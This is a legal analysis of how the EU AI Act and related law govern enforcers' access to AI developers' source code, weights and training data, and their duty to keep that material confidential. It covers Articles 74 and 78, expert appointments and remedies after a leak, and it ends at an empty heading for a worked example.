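# Confidentiality duties and source-code access under the EU AI Act

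## The AI Act's enforcers and the secrets developers hold

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The officials who enforce it sometimes need to see material that a company keeps secret, such as the source code of a tool that ranks job applicants, the data used to develop it, or the inner workings of a large language model. The Act empowers them to request this material, and Article 78 requires them to keep it confidential.

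Enforcers can only check information they can see, but sharing a secret with many people makes it more likely to get out. How serious this problem is depends a good deal on how many enforcers there are and what a company would lose if one of them accidentally disclosed its secrets.

### Two sets of rules

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models they are built on. A system is something people or organisations can use for a purpose, such as a chatbot or a tool for reading X-rays. The Act bans a few uses and barely regulates most systems. Between these are high-risk systems, which are used in areas the Act lists as sensitive. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, biometric identification and law enforcement. Annex I lists older EU product-safety laws covering products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and AI that performs a safety function in one of these products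 can also count as high-risk. A system's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems must meet detailed requirements aimed at faults such as bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack.

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Every provider of such a model must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most capable models are classed as models with systemic risk, either because they reach a set level of capability or because the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them. Their providers must also assess and reduce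 the risk of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these harms.

### Who enforces them

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is the only supervisor of general-purpose models. Its acts are legally the Commission's. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, order a provider to fix a problem, and fine a provider that refuses.

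National bodies do most of the oversight of high-risk systems. Before sale, some systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how governments are implementing the Act, notes that this requirement covers certain biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside assessment under older safety laws. Providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves. Market surveillance authorities, which are usually national, check products and AI systems already on the market. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Some are specialists, such as the financial supervisors that check the AI banks use in their financial services and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks the EU's own institutions.

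The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. It has no enforcement powers, but its members may still be exposed to a company's secrets. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model it suspects of posing a risk across the EU, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

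In July 2026 the EU moved some national enforcement of the AI Act to Brussels through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July. The law firm Orrick counts eight changes in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), two of which matter for secrecy. One delays the high-risk rules. The other gives the AI Office exclusive charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group developed both, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep charge of some systems built on their developer's own model, including AI in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure.

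The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority in this new area, including the power to demand source code. It is also responsible for any outside assessment before sale, though notified bodies carry it out on its behalf. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model now answers to the AI Office for both the model and the product, which probably means fewer people handle its files.

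Other providers face a more scattered set of enforcers, and many countries have not finished designating theirs. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to do so. By 17 June 2026, on the Future of Life Institute's count, nine of the 27 had designated both required kinds (a market surveillance authority and the authority that appoints notified bodies), twelve had got part of the way, and six had designated none. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against states that fail to designate their authorities, according to its page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. National arrangements also vary widely. Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner, Ireland designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, and a Dutch draft law proposes ten. A company selling one high-risk system across the EU could in time face dozens of authorities, each with its own staff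 and computer systems.

### What developers keep secret

Source code is the human-readable program text of a system. The Act uses the term without defining it. A rival who obtained a company's code would save engineering time, and an attacker could search it for weaknesses. These risks are serious, but the code is often not an AI developer's most valuable asset. In *Trade Secrets In The AI Era*, an article for the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Maienza (2025) argues that the competitive edge often lies in how developers train their systems. Her list of assets worth protecting includes data pipelines, training protocols, model weights and evaluation frameworks. She doesn't discuss how losing each would harm a developer, but the differences matter for judging whether a given safeguard is good enough.

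Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run and alter the model without paying for the training, and can try to strip out its safeguards. The provider can patch stolen code or change a leaked password, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights. If the model has systemic risk, the damage could also reach far beyond the provider, because the harms on the Commission's list become easier for whoever holds the copy to cause. The Commission treats weights and code separately. Article 92 of the Act, on evaluating general-purpose models, mentions source code by name, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fining cases, adds model weights as a further item that officials may ask to access.

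Providers spend money collecting and cleaning the data their models learn from, and a competitor that obtained this training data could avoid that expense. Many providers, though, probably worry more about legal risk. Maienza notes that in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times wants to see the training data to support its copyright claims, and OpenAI replies that the data is a core trade secret. A leaked data set could give other claimants the same evidence without a court order. It could also expose personal information about people who have no stake in the dispute.

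Training methods are a different sort of secret because a person can remember them. An expert who has read how a company orders its training runs, or how it rewards a model for good answers, cannot unlearn it and may one day work for a competitor. Security measures built around files do little to protect what someone remembers.

The last kind of secret is internal test results, which show what the model could do when its developer tested its limits and where its safeguards failed. A rival would learn something from them, but they would be most useful to someone looking for a way around the safeguards. Companies also guard them because poor results look bad in the press and in court.

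### When information counts as a trade secret

EU law protects much of this material as trade secrets, though not all of it automatically. The test comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), and it has three parts:

1. The information is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
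2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, in the circumstances, to keep it secret.

The first part applies to information "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A training set made entirely of public web pages may therefore qualify, because the selection is secret even if anyone can read each page. Commercial value is also a fairly broad concept. The directive's preamble counts information as valuable where its disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. Embarrassing test results might therefore qualify, but the directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, so a provider could not rely on trade-secret law to conceal evidence of an offence.

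The third part makes lawyers nervous about regulators. Maienza warns that disclosures made for compliance "may risk undermining future enforcement of trade secret rights" if companies make them without a plan. Giving a file to officials should not count as carelessness when the law requires it and the officials owe a duty of secrecy. A company that sent its training recipe without marking it confidential would be in a weaker position.

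A leak is hard to undo because information that becomes common knowledge in the trade no longer meets the first part of the test. The owner can still take legal action against whoever leaked it, but no court can make it secret again. The EU Trade Secrets Directive does not forbid disclosures that other EU or national law requires, so a provider cannot refuse a valid demand under the AI Act simply by citing the directive.

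### When the powers start

The Act's provisions take effect on different dates, and Article 113 sets most of them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows which dates the Omnibus changed.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 78 on confidentiality; duties of providers of general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies |
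| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to investigate, evaluate and fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 10 August 2026 | The procedural regulation |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under the Annex I product laws |

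Article 78's confidentiality duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Some websites give 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but Article 113 lists Article 78 among the exceptions that began a year earlier. Officials therefore owed confidentiality for a year before the AI Office could compel a provider to show it anything. The procedural regulation entered into force eight days after the powers it governs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

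According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the legislators delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. An authority may use the Act's source-code power only to check a system against the high-risk requirements, and no system has to meet those before 2 December 2027, so authorities have no systems to use it on until then. Even afterwards it will apply to existing products only gradually, because a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the requirements only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

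None of this affects general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* made that point while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, and the final text confirms it. For the next year, then, the secrets most directly at stake belong to the companies that build the large models, and the enforcer is the AI Office.

Those companies and their trade associations tend to argue that the safeguards are too weak for what officials may ask to see. Maienza, for one, describes providers as uncertain about how much discretion regulators have to reject their redactions. Many safety researchers and civil-society groups want enforcers to see and publish more. Defenders of the confidentiality rules reply that a firm promise of secrecy makes companies readier to share. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which judged the AI Office's planned staff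 and budget too small for its job, and an office short of staff and money may struggle to keep secrets however strict the rules are. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press, for *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) suggested that the new powers could strain already tense relations with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

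## What the confidentiality article requires of officials and experts

Article 78 has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 imposes a general duty of secrecy, and paragraph 2 adds rules on collecting, storing and deleting information. The rest mostly govern how authorities share information with each other and with foreign regulators.

### Who owes the duty

Paragraph 1 binds notified bodies, market surveillance authorities, the Commission and "any other natural or legal person involved" in applying the Act, according to the text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 78 Confidentiality*. The quoted phrase covers both individuals and organisations, such as a freelance tester whom an authority hires or a firm that employs one. It may not cover a company that only stores an authority's files, since that is hardly applying the Act, so an authority would be wise to bind such a company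 by contract.

Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act shows that other articles repeat the duty for the national bodies that appoint notified bodies, for the scientific panel, and for authorities that protect fundamental rights and may ask for documents about high-risk systems. Articles 53 and 55, on the duties of providers of general-purpose models, each end with a clause applying Article 78 to any documents obtained under them, "including trade secrets". Articles 91 and 92, on requests for information and evaluations, have no such clause. The omission probably makes no difference, because Article 78(1) already covers whatever officials obtain in their work.

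The confidentiality duty applies "in accordance with Union or national law", so much of its detail comes from other laws. Austrian and Portuguese officials, for example, owe a provider the same secrecy in principle, but the national rules and the penalties for breaking them differ.

### The interests it protects

Article 78(1) lists five interests that confidentiality must protect. Only one clearly belongs to companies: their intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, "including source code". The other four are the effective enforcement of the Act, public and national security, the conduct of criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. An inspector who warned a company about a surprise inspection would therefore breach the article even though no company lost a secret. The article exempts disclosures that EU trade-secret law allows,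 such as some whistleblowing.

Model weights and training data are not on the list, but they would normally count as confidential business information anyway, and the words "in particular" show that the list is open. Naming source code mainly prevents an argument over whether code is business information. The Commission's draft law on the security of digital products has almost the same list, including source code (*Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022)), so the drafters probably reused a standard formula.

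*Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble, gives the aim of confidentiality as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities at EU and national level. Defenders of the article usually give a different reason, that secrecy makes companies more willing to share information.

### Requesting, storing and deleting code

Paragraph 2 sets three practical duties. Suppose a market surveillance authority has lawfully demanded the source code of a hiring tool. The provider probably keeps that code in a repository, an archive that holds the program files and records every change, who made it and often why. Repositories tend to contain more than the finished program, and can include abandoned experiments, engineers' comments about known faults and passwords saved by mistake.

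An authority may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk and exercising its powers. If it suspects that a hiring tool marks down applicants with career breaks, it needs the code that prepares and scores applications, in the version on the market, but not the billing code or ten years of edits. But an inspector often can't tell which files matter before seeing the others. Working on the provider's own computers would help, because the inspector could read many files while copying few.

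The Act does not define "strictly necessary". A critic writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the standard sets a disproportionately high threshold for regulators. However, the critic applies the phrase to disclosure, whereas Article 78 applies it to what authorities request. The critic also quotes a rule that confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement. Article 78 contains no such rule, and the closest it comes is listing effective implementation among the protected interests. The complaint still has some merit, since a provider could use an undefined standard to dispute a request file by file.

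The authority must also protect the copy with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". Article 78 does not prescribe a technical standard, a level of encryption or an outside audit. For the hiring tool, adequate measures would presumably mean an encrypted copy on a machine with no internet connection, a short list of people who may open it and a log of when they do. A model's weights would need much stronger protection.

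Surprisingly, paragraph 2 does not require an authority to tell the provider about a breach. A provider that learns of a breach quickly can change its passwords and fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them. EU data-protection law requires organisations to report many leaks of personal data to a supervisory authority, generally within 72 hours, but that rule exists to protect individuals, and a source-code repository may contain little personal data.

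Finally, the authority must delete the data once it is no longer needed for the purpose for which it was obtained. For a repository, that should include backups, copies on inspectors' laptops and anything a contractor holds. It is less clear whether the authority must also delete notes and passages quoted in a report, because the article refers only to "the data collected".

An authority may need to keep the code for a long time. In cases about general-purpose models, the European Commission's procedural regulation allows a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and time spent in court is added to the limit. The Commission could therefore have a lawful reason to keep a provider's code as evidence for more than a decade. The duty to delete also applies only "in accordance with applicable Union or national law",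 which leaves room for rules on public archives.

These three duties bind "authorities", a narrower group than paragraph 1 covers. On a natural reading, that excludes hired testers and notified bodies, which are often private companies. Other provisions partly fill this gap. Article 31 requires notified bodies to meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements", though it does not require them to delete a provider's files. The procedural regulation extends all three duties to experts whom the Commission appoints for evaluations.

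The Commission's 2021 proposal contained none of the three duties. The article, then numbered 70, bound only national authorities and notified bodies. *Article 70*, the search company Algolia's copy of a later draft, shows the negotiators' main changes. They extended the article to the Commission and "any other natural or legal person", and they inserted a new paragraph 1a with the three duties. They probably added the Commission because the Act was by then going to give it direct power over general-purpose models. That draft tied deletion to the purpose for which an authority *requested* the data. In a smaller, later change, the negotiators replaced this with the purpose for which the authority *obtained* the data, so the final text also covers material that a company sends without being asked.

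### Professional secrecy and notified bodies

Commission staff also have a much older confidentiality duty under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It forbids members of EU institutions and committees, officials and other EU staff to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave. This includes, in particular, information about companies, their business relations and their costs. Because the duty is in a treaty, lawmakers could not remove it by amending the AI Act. It does not cover national officials, who are subject to their own country's secrecy laws.

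The EU's General Court held in *Bank Austria* (2006) that professional secrecy covers information only if a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest in keeping it secret objectively deserves protection. Unpublished source code and weights should easily meet these conditions. A company's wish to hide the details of its own infringement does not deserve protection, so a provider could not use Article 339 to stop the Commission from describing how the provider broke the Act.

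Articles 31 and 33 set separate rules for notified bodies, which must have documented procedures for keeping information confidential among their staff, committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors. Their staff owe professional secrecy about everything they learn, except towards the national authority that supervises the body, which can ask to see the provider's documents. A notified body may subcontract work only if the provider agrees, and it remains fully responsible for the subcontractor's work. The provider therefore has some control over who sees its files during an assessment before sale.

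### Outside experts

A provider has less control when the Commission appoints an independent expert to evaluate a general-purpose model. Under Article 3 of the procedural regulation, the Commission must assess before the appointment whether the expert has, or has access to, information security protocols, and the expert must commit to maintaining them throughout. Article 3 also requires the expert to comply with Article 339 and make a declaration of interest.

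To judge independence, the Commission looks at whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. That is a fairly short period in an industry where researchers often move between companies and institutes. The Commission might not have to consider the contract of an expert who finished consulting for a rival 13 months earlier.

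Providers can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert, but they have no veto. Their objections must concern the Act's criteria for experts, which are expertise, independence and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. A provider worried about an expert's computer security would have to argue that weak security shows a lack of diligence. The Commission may, but need not, end an appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, if the expert fails to keep up adequate confidentiality measures, or if a provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. An expert whose appointment ends still knows what they have already seen.

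The regulation is stricter about the outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's file for a company facing a fine. They must report any job they take with that company or its competitors during the investigation or in the three years after it. Article 3 has no matching rule for the Commission's own experts. They must still keep information secret after their appointment ends, but they do not have to tell anyone if they join a competitor.

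The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets separate rules for members of the scientific panel. Each member signs a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's security rules for sensitive information. During their two-year term, members cannot work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The declaration form attached to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) covers jobs, advisory roles and research funding over the past five years, and the Commission publishes the answers of those it selects.

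Panel members do not get automatic access to company files. The rapporteur, a member who leads one of the panel's tasks, can ask a provider for information if at least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) supports the request. The AI Office checks that the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse if it foresees a risk to data security. If it agrees, it gives access through a secure channel, and only to the rapporteur and normally no more than two contributors, who must first declare how they will keep the data confidential.

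### After a leak

Article 78 sets no penalty, and the Act's fining rules mostly don't cover leaks by enforcers. Article 99 requires member states to penalise infringements by "operators", meaning providers, deployers, importers and other companies or bodies that supply or use AI, but not authorities acting as enforcers. Article 100 allows the European Data Protection Supervisor to fine EU institutions, but only over banned AI practices or AI systems that don't comply. Article 101 covers fines on providers of general-purpose models. An official who passed a company's code to a rival would break the Act but not risk a fine under it.

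Notified bodies are the exception, because they can be fined for breaching Article 31, which contains their confidentiality rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for smaller firms. A national authority can also suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation, and the body must then tell the affected providers within ten days. Notified bodies generally need liability insurance too, so a provider that sues one may have a better chance of being paid.

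Officials who breach confidentiality face consequences under other laws. The EU's Staff Regulations forbid unauthorised disclosure, and penalties run from a written warning to dismissal, with a reduced pension in some cases. The Commission can also make officials repay losses the EU suffered through their serious misconduct. Criminal penalties come mostly from national law. France, for example, punishes a breach of professional secrecy with up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. EU officials have immunity for acts they perform in their official capacity, but this would probably not cover selling a company's code, and the Commission can waive it.

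Discipline and prison terms do not compensate the provider. For that it would have to sue the EU under Article 340 of the Treaty, which requires the EU to make good damage that its institutions or staff cause in the performance of their duties. The Court of Justice set out the current test in *Bergaderm* (2000), a case about suntan oil. The claimant must show three things:

1. The institution broke a rule intended to give rights to individuals, and the breach was sufficiently serious.
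2. The claimant suffered actual damage.
3. The breach directly caused that damage.

A rule protecting a company's secrets should count as giving it rights. How serious a breach is depends on how much discretion the institution had. An official has no discretion to hand code to a competitor, so proving the disclosure might be enough to show a serious breach. A claim over a hack would be harder to win, because "adequate" security leaves the Commission some choice, and a court might well find that it had taken reasonable precautions. The provider would also need to prove that the leak came from the Commission, which could be difficult because the provider's own employees, its cloud supplier and perhaps several national authorities may have had the same files.

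Companies and individuals have won damages from the Commission for breaches of confidentiality, but rarely enough to matter to a large AI developer. Stanley Adams gave the Commission documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, which identified him from copies the Commission handed over. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for failing to warn him of the danger, but halved his compensation because he had been careless himself. In *Idromacchine* (2011), the General Court found that the Commission had breached professional secrecy by publishing damaging statements about an Italian manufacturer. It awarded €20,000 for reputational harm but rejected the claim for lost business. A provider whose weights leaked would claim far more, and it would have to prove the loss.

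If a national authority leaked the code, the provider would sue in that country's courts. EU law requires member states to compensate those harmed by their breaches of EU law under essentially the same three conditions, though national law can set less strict ones.

Article 340 refers to the EU's institutions and "servants", and a court might have to decide whether an independent expert is a servant. Experts evaluate models on the Commission's behalf, which would help the provider argue that they are. The Commission can also hire evaluators through public procurement, under contracts that will normally contain a confidentiality clause. But the provider is not a party to the contract, so any damages under it would go to the Commission. The provider would have to sue the expert directly, probably under trade-secret law, and an academic or a small testing firm is unlikely to have enough money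 to cover the loss.

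## When authorities may demand the source code of a high-risk system

Under Article 74 of the Act, a market surveillance authority examining a high-risk system starts with the provider's documentation and data. It may demand the source code only if these are not enough to judge whether the system complies.

### Documentation and data come first

Article 74(12) gives authorities "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets the provider used to train, tune and test it, but only to the extent relevant and necessary for their tasks (European Commission, *Article 74*). Authorities don't have to suspect a breach or try other means first.

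The documentation should be substantial, because Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices, where the data came from, how staff cleaned it and how they tested the system. Providers must keep this file for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the Act sets no such period for the data sets. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, a legal commentary on Article 74, report the criticism that the data may no longer exist when an authority asks for it. EU data-protection law adds to the problem by barring companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

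Authorities can get remote access "where appropriate and subject to security safeguards", for example through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. The provider could then keep the data on its own servers while an inspector searches it, so there would be no second copy to leak.

It is less clear whether "full access" lets an authority run the system. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on explaining AI decisions, reads Article 74(12) as covering data sets and normally not allowing regulators to feed a model new data and watch its responses. That seems right, since the API in Article 74(12) is for accessing the documentation and data. But authorities can test a system by other means. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, lets them acquire a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it, and Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets them do this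 remotely. An inspector could open a customer account and submit invented inputs. This would work well for a product on open sale but badly for one sold only to a few hospitals the provider knows.

### What an authority must show to see the code

Under Article 74(13) the authority needs a reasoned request, and it gets access only if two conditions hold:

1. **Necessity.** It needs the source code to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act.
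2. **Exhaustion.** Testing, auditing and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note that the Act does not elaborate on either condition, even in its preamble. No authority has yet used the power, so what follows is an interpretation of the text.

To show necessity, an authority would have to name a requirement and explain what the code could reveal about it. Section 2 covers risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The link is easy to make for some of these, since code can show whether the system records the events it should or whether a human operator's command to stop it takes effect.

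Bias and accuracy are harder, because a machine-learning system gets much of its behaviour from training. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) argues that source code will often add little to an explanation of such a system, although authorities investigating an accident would still want it. A provider could resist a request by arguing that code that explains little is hardly necessary. However, most AI products also contain ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs, applies cut-offs and ranks the results. A fault in that software can produce biased results even if the model is sound, and reading the code is a good way to find it.

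The necessity condition also excludes many investigations. An authority cannot use Article 74(13) to check whether a provider has registered its system, runs a proper quality management system or has broken one of the Act's bans, because those rules are outside Section 2. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), could narrow the power further by letting the Commission limit the Section 2 requirements for AI in products where older product law protects people equally well. It also took AI in machinery out of Article 74's reach, so an authority examining an industrial robot's safety system will have to rely on machinery law instead.

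Because the exhaustion condition contains the word "or", the authority need not run every conceivable test if the tests it did run could not answer the question. The authority would be wise to record each check, its result and what remained unclear. Only checks based on the provider's data and documentation count, so the authority does not have to buy the product or inspect premises first. Poor documentation will make those checks fail sooner, so a provider that wants to keep its code private has good reason to document the system well.

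Better testing methods may make the exhaustion condition harder to meet. *Rule of Thumb* presents a technique for explaining a system from its past outputs, without query access to the model. If such techniques prove reliable, a provider could argue that an authority has not shown its checks were insufficient until it has tried one.

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou suggest that it is appropriate for authorities to use the power when a system may interfere with fundamental rights. That is a sensible way to choose cases, but even a very serious suspicion would not excuse an authority from meeting both conditions.

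### If the provider disagrees

The authority first decides whether the conditions hold, as the Act does not assign that decision to a neutral body. Under Regulation 2019/1020, the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Unless the matter is urgent, it must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond beforehand. A provider that still refuses probably risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching its duty to demonstrate compliance. If it supplies false or incomplete information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%.

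The provider can then go to a national court. Regulation 2019/1020 lets member states choose whether their authorities use these powers directly, through other public bodies or by applying to a court, so a judge could hear the same dispute before disclosure in one country and after it in another.

If a court rules for the provider after an inspector has read the code, it can order the return of the copies, but it can't undo the disclosure. A provider would want the court to suspend the request beforehand, and national procedure determines how easy it is to get a suspension. Judges will have little to guide them. Regulation 2019/1020 has applied since July 2021, but no national court had referred a question about it to the Court of Justice when Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou wrote their commentary.

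### How the two conditions entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal set fewer conditions for access. Gross (2021), in *Proposal for AI Act*, a Commission slide presentation for member states' officials, listed only a reasoned request and a need for access to assess compliance. Gross noted that this was in line with international negotiations on protecting source code. The EU's trade agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom, for example, forbid each side to demand access to software companies' source code, subject to exceptions. A power to demand code only to check compliance is easier to defend under such rules than a general right of access.

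Member states wanted more detail, and a Council of the EU (2022) working paper explained that its changes would clarify how much access authorities should have to data and information, "in particular the source code" (in the original French, "en particulier le code source"). The Council's position of 6 December 2022 contained both conditions in nearly their present wording. It also moved the access rules into the article on market surveillance, a move that Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou identify as the main structural change.

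In June 2023 Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments removed source code from this power and instead gave authorities access to "the training and trained models" and their relevant parameters, once all other reasonable ways of checking had failed. In the final negotiations, the negotiators put the Council's wording in Article 74 and kept Parliament's in Annex VII, which governs notified bodies.

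### Whether source code includes the weights

This history is directly relevant to whether an authority can use Article 74(13) to obtain a model's weights. Article 74(13) mentions only source code, and weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, because nobody writes them. Annex VII, however, expressly mentions trained models and parameters. Parliament asked for market surveillance authorities to have the same access and did not get it, which is fairly strong evidence that the negotiators knew the difference between source code and weights.

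A market surveillance authority probably cannot demand a model's weights under Article 74(13), although no court has ruled on the point. An authority could argue that a court should read "source code" to include weights, because the purpose of the power is to let authorities assess a system, and for many systems the code is of little use for that without the weights. I don't think this argument succeeds, because the power is still useful for the software around the model, and the words "only when" suggest that the legislators meant to limit it.

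Point 4.5 in the European Commission's *Annex VII* gives notified bodies broader access, which extends to "the training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters". A notified body must make a reasoned request and need the access to assess conformity. All other reasonable means must also have been exhausted *and* have proved insufficient, which makes the test a little stricter than the one in Article 74(13). Before that stage, the notified body can examine the data sets, ask for more evidence and run its own tests.

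A provider also has a stronger incentive to cooperate with a notified body than with a market surveillance authority, because it needs the body's certificate before it can sell its system. The provider chooses and pays the body, and can withdraw its application if it dislikes a request, but it cannot withdraw from an authority's investigation.

However, few systems go through this process, and among the Annex III uses only some biometric ones do. The Omnibus applies point 4.5 to notified bodies that assess AI in medical devices and other Annex I products, where outside assessment is more common. Oddly, the Act gives bodies that are often private companies its deepest access to high-risk systems, and Article 78's deletion duty probably does not bind them.

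### The older power over embedded software

Access to source code is only partly a new power, although Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou describe it as one that Regulation 2019/1020 did not contain. Article 14 of that regulation already lets authorities demand technical information about a product, including access to embedded software, where they need it to assess compliance. Its drafters had physical goods in mind, such as the control program inside a lift. Article 14 has no exhaustion condition.

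| Power | Who holds it | What it covers | What the holder must show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(a) | Market surveillance authorities, AI Office | Documents, technical data, embedded software | For software, a need for access to assess compliance |
| AI Act, Article 74(12) | Market surveillance authorities, AI Office | Documentation and data sets | Relevance and necessity for its tasks |
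| AI Act, Article 74(13) | Market surveillance authorities, AI Office | Source code | Necessity for checking Section 2, and checks exhausted or insufficient |
| AI Act, Annex VII, point 4.5 | Notified bodies | Training and trained models, relevant parameters | Necessity for checking Section 2, and all other reasonable means exhausted and insufficient |
| AI Act, Article 75a(6) | AI Office | "Access to, and explanations relating to" AI systems | No specific test |

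An authority that wants a high-risk system's source code normally has to meet the exhaustion condition in Article 74(13). It could argue that the older Regulation 2019/1020 lets it skip that condition, since Article 74 applies that regulation to AI systems and treats them as products. But a specific rule normally overrides a general one, and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou apply that principle to the two laws. If the general power covered the same code on easier terms, Article 74(13) would serve no purpose. The older power probably still matters for AI systems that are not high-risk, to which Article 74(13) does not apply.

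### How the AI Office uses the power

The AI Office has the Article 74 powers over systems that it alone supervises. Article 75a, added by the Omnibus, sets out how it may use them. The AI Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, without first opening a formal investigation. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes an online form where people can report a suspected breach, giving the country where it happened and a detailed description.

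The AI Office can ask for code by simple request or by decision. Either way, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A provider may ignore a simple request without penalty, but if it replies, it can be fined for incorrect or misleading information. A cautious provider might prefer a decision. Handing over a secret because the law requires it should not weaken the secret's legal protection, but this is less certain if the provider had a choice.

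A decision is binding, and a provider that does not comply risks the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, plus a daily penalty until it does. The regulation's wording on the daily penalty is clumsy, but the natural reading is up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that would be up to about €1.4 million a day. The provider can challenge the decision before the EU courts in Luxembourg. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a provider that wants to withhold its code in the meantime has to ask the court for an interim order.

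The AI Office can also inspect premises in the EU. Its officials may examine and copy data in any medium, question staff and seal rooms, and the police can help if the company obstructs them. Where national law requires a warrant, the judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether it is necessary. Many of the largest developers keep their engineers and servers outside Europe, where officials cannot enter on their own authority. The AI Office may inspect remotely, but the Act does not specify how remote inspections work.

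These extra powers could be used to get round the conditions on source code. An inspector copying records from a laptop might copy a code repository too. Article 75a(6) also lets the AI Office order a provider to give "access to, and explanations relating to" its AI systems. The EU's Digital Services Act contains a similar power over the largest platforms, but it refers to "databases and algorithms". The AI Act's wording surely lets the AI Office require a provider to let it use a system and explain how it works, which is more than national authorities get under Article 74(12). It is doubtful that the AI Office could demand the code or the weights this way.

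The preamble to the Omnibus states that the AI Office may not use a general power to circumvent the limits on a more specific one. This was probably written with the older powers in Regulation 2019/1020 in mind, and it doesn't clearly cover inspections or access orders, which the Omnibus regulates. But Article 74(13) allows access to source code "only when" both conditions hold, and it exempts no method of getting the code. If officials copied a provider's code without meeting those conditions, the provider would have a good case.

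### A worked example: a CV-screening tool

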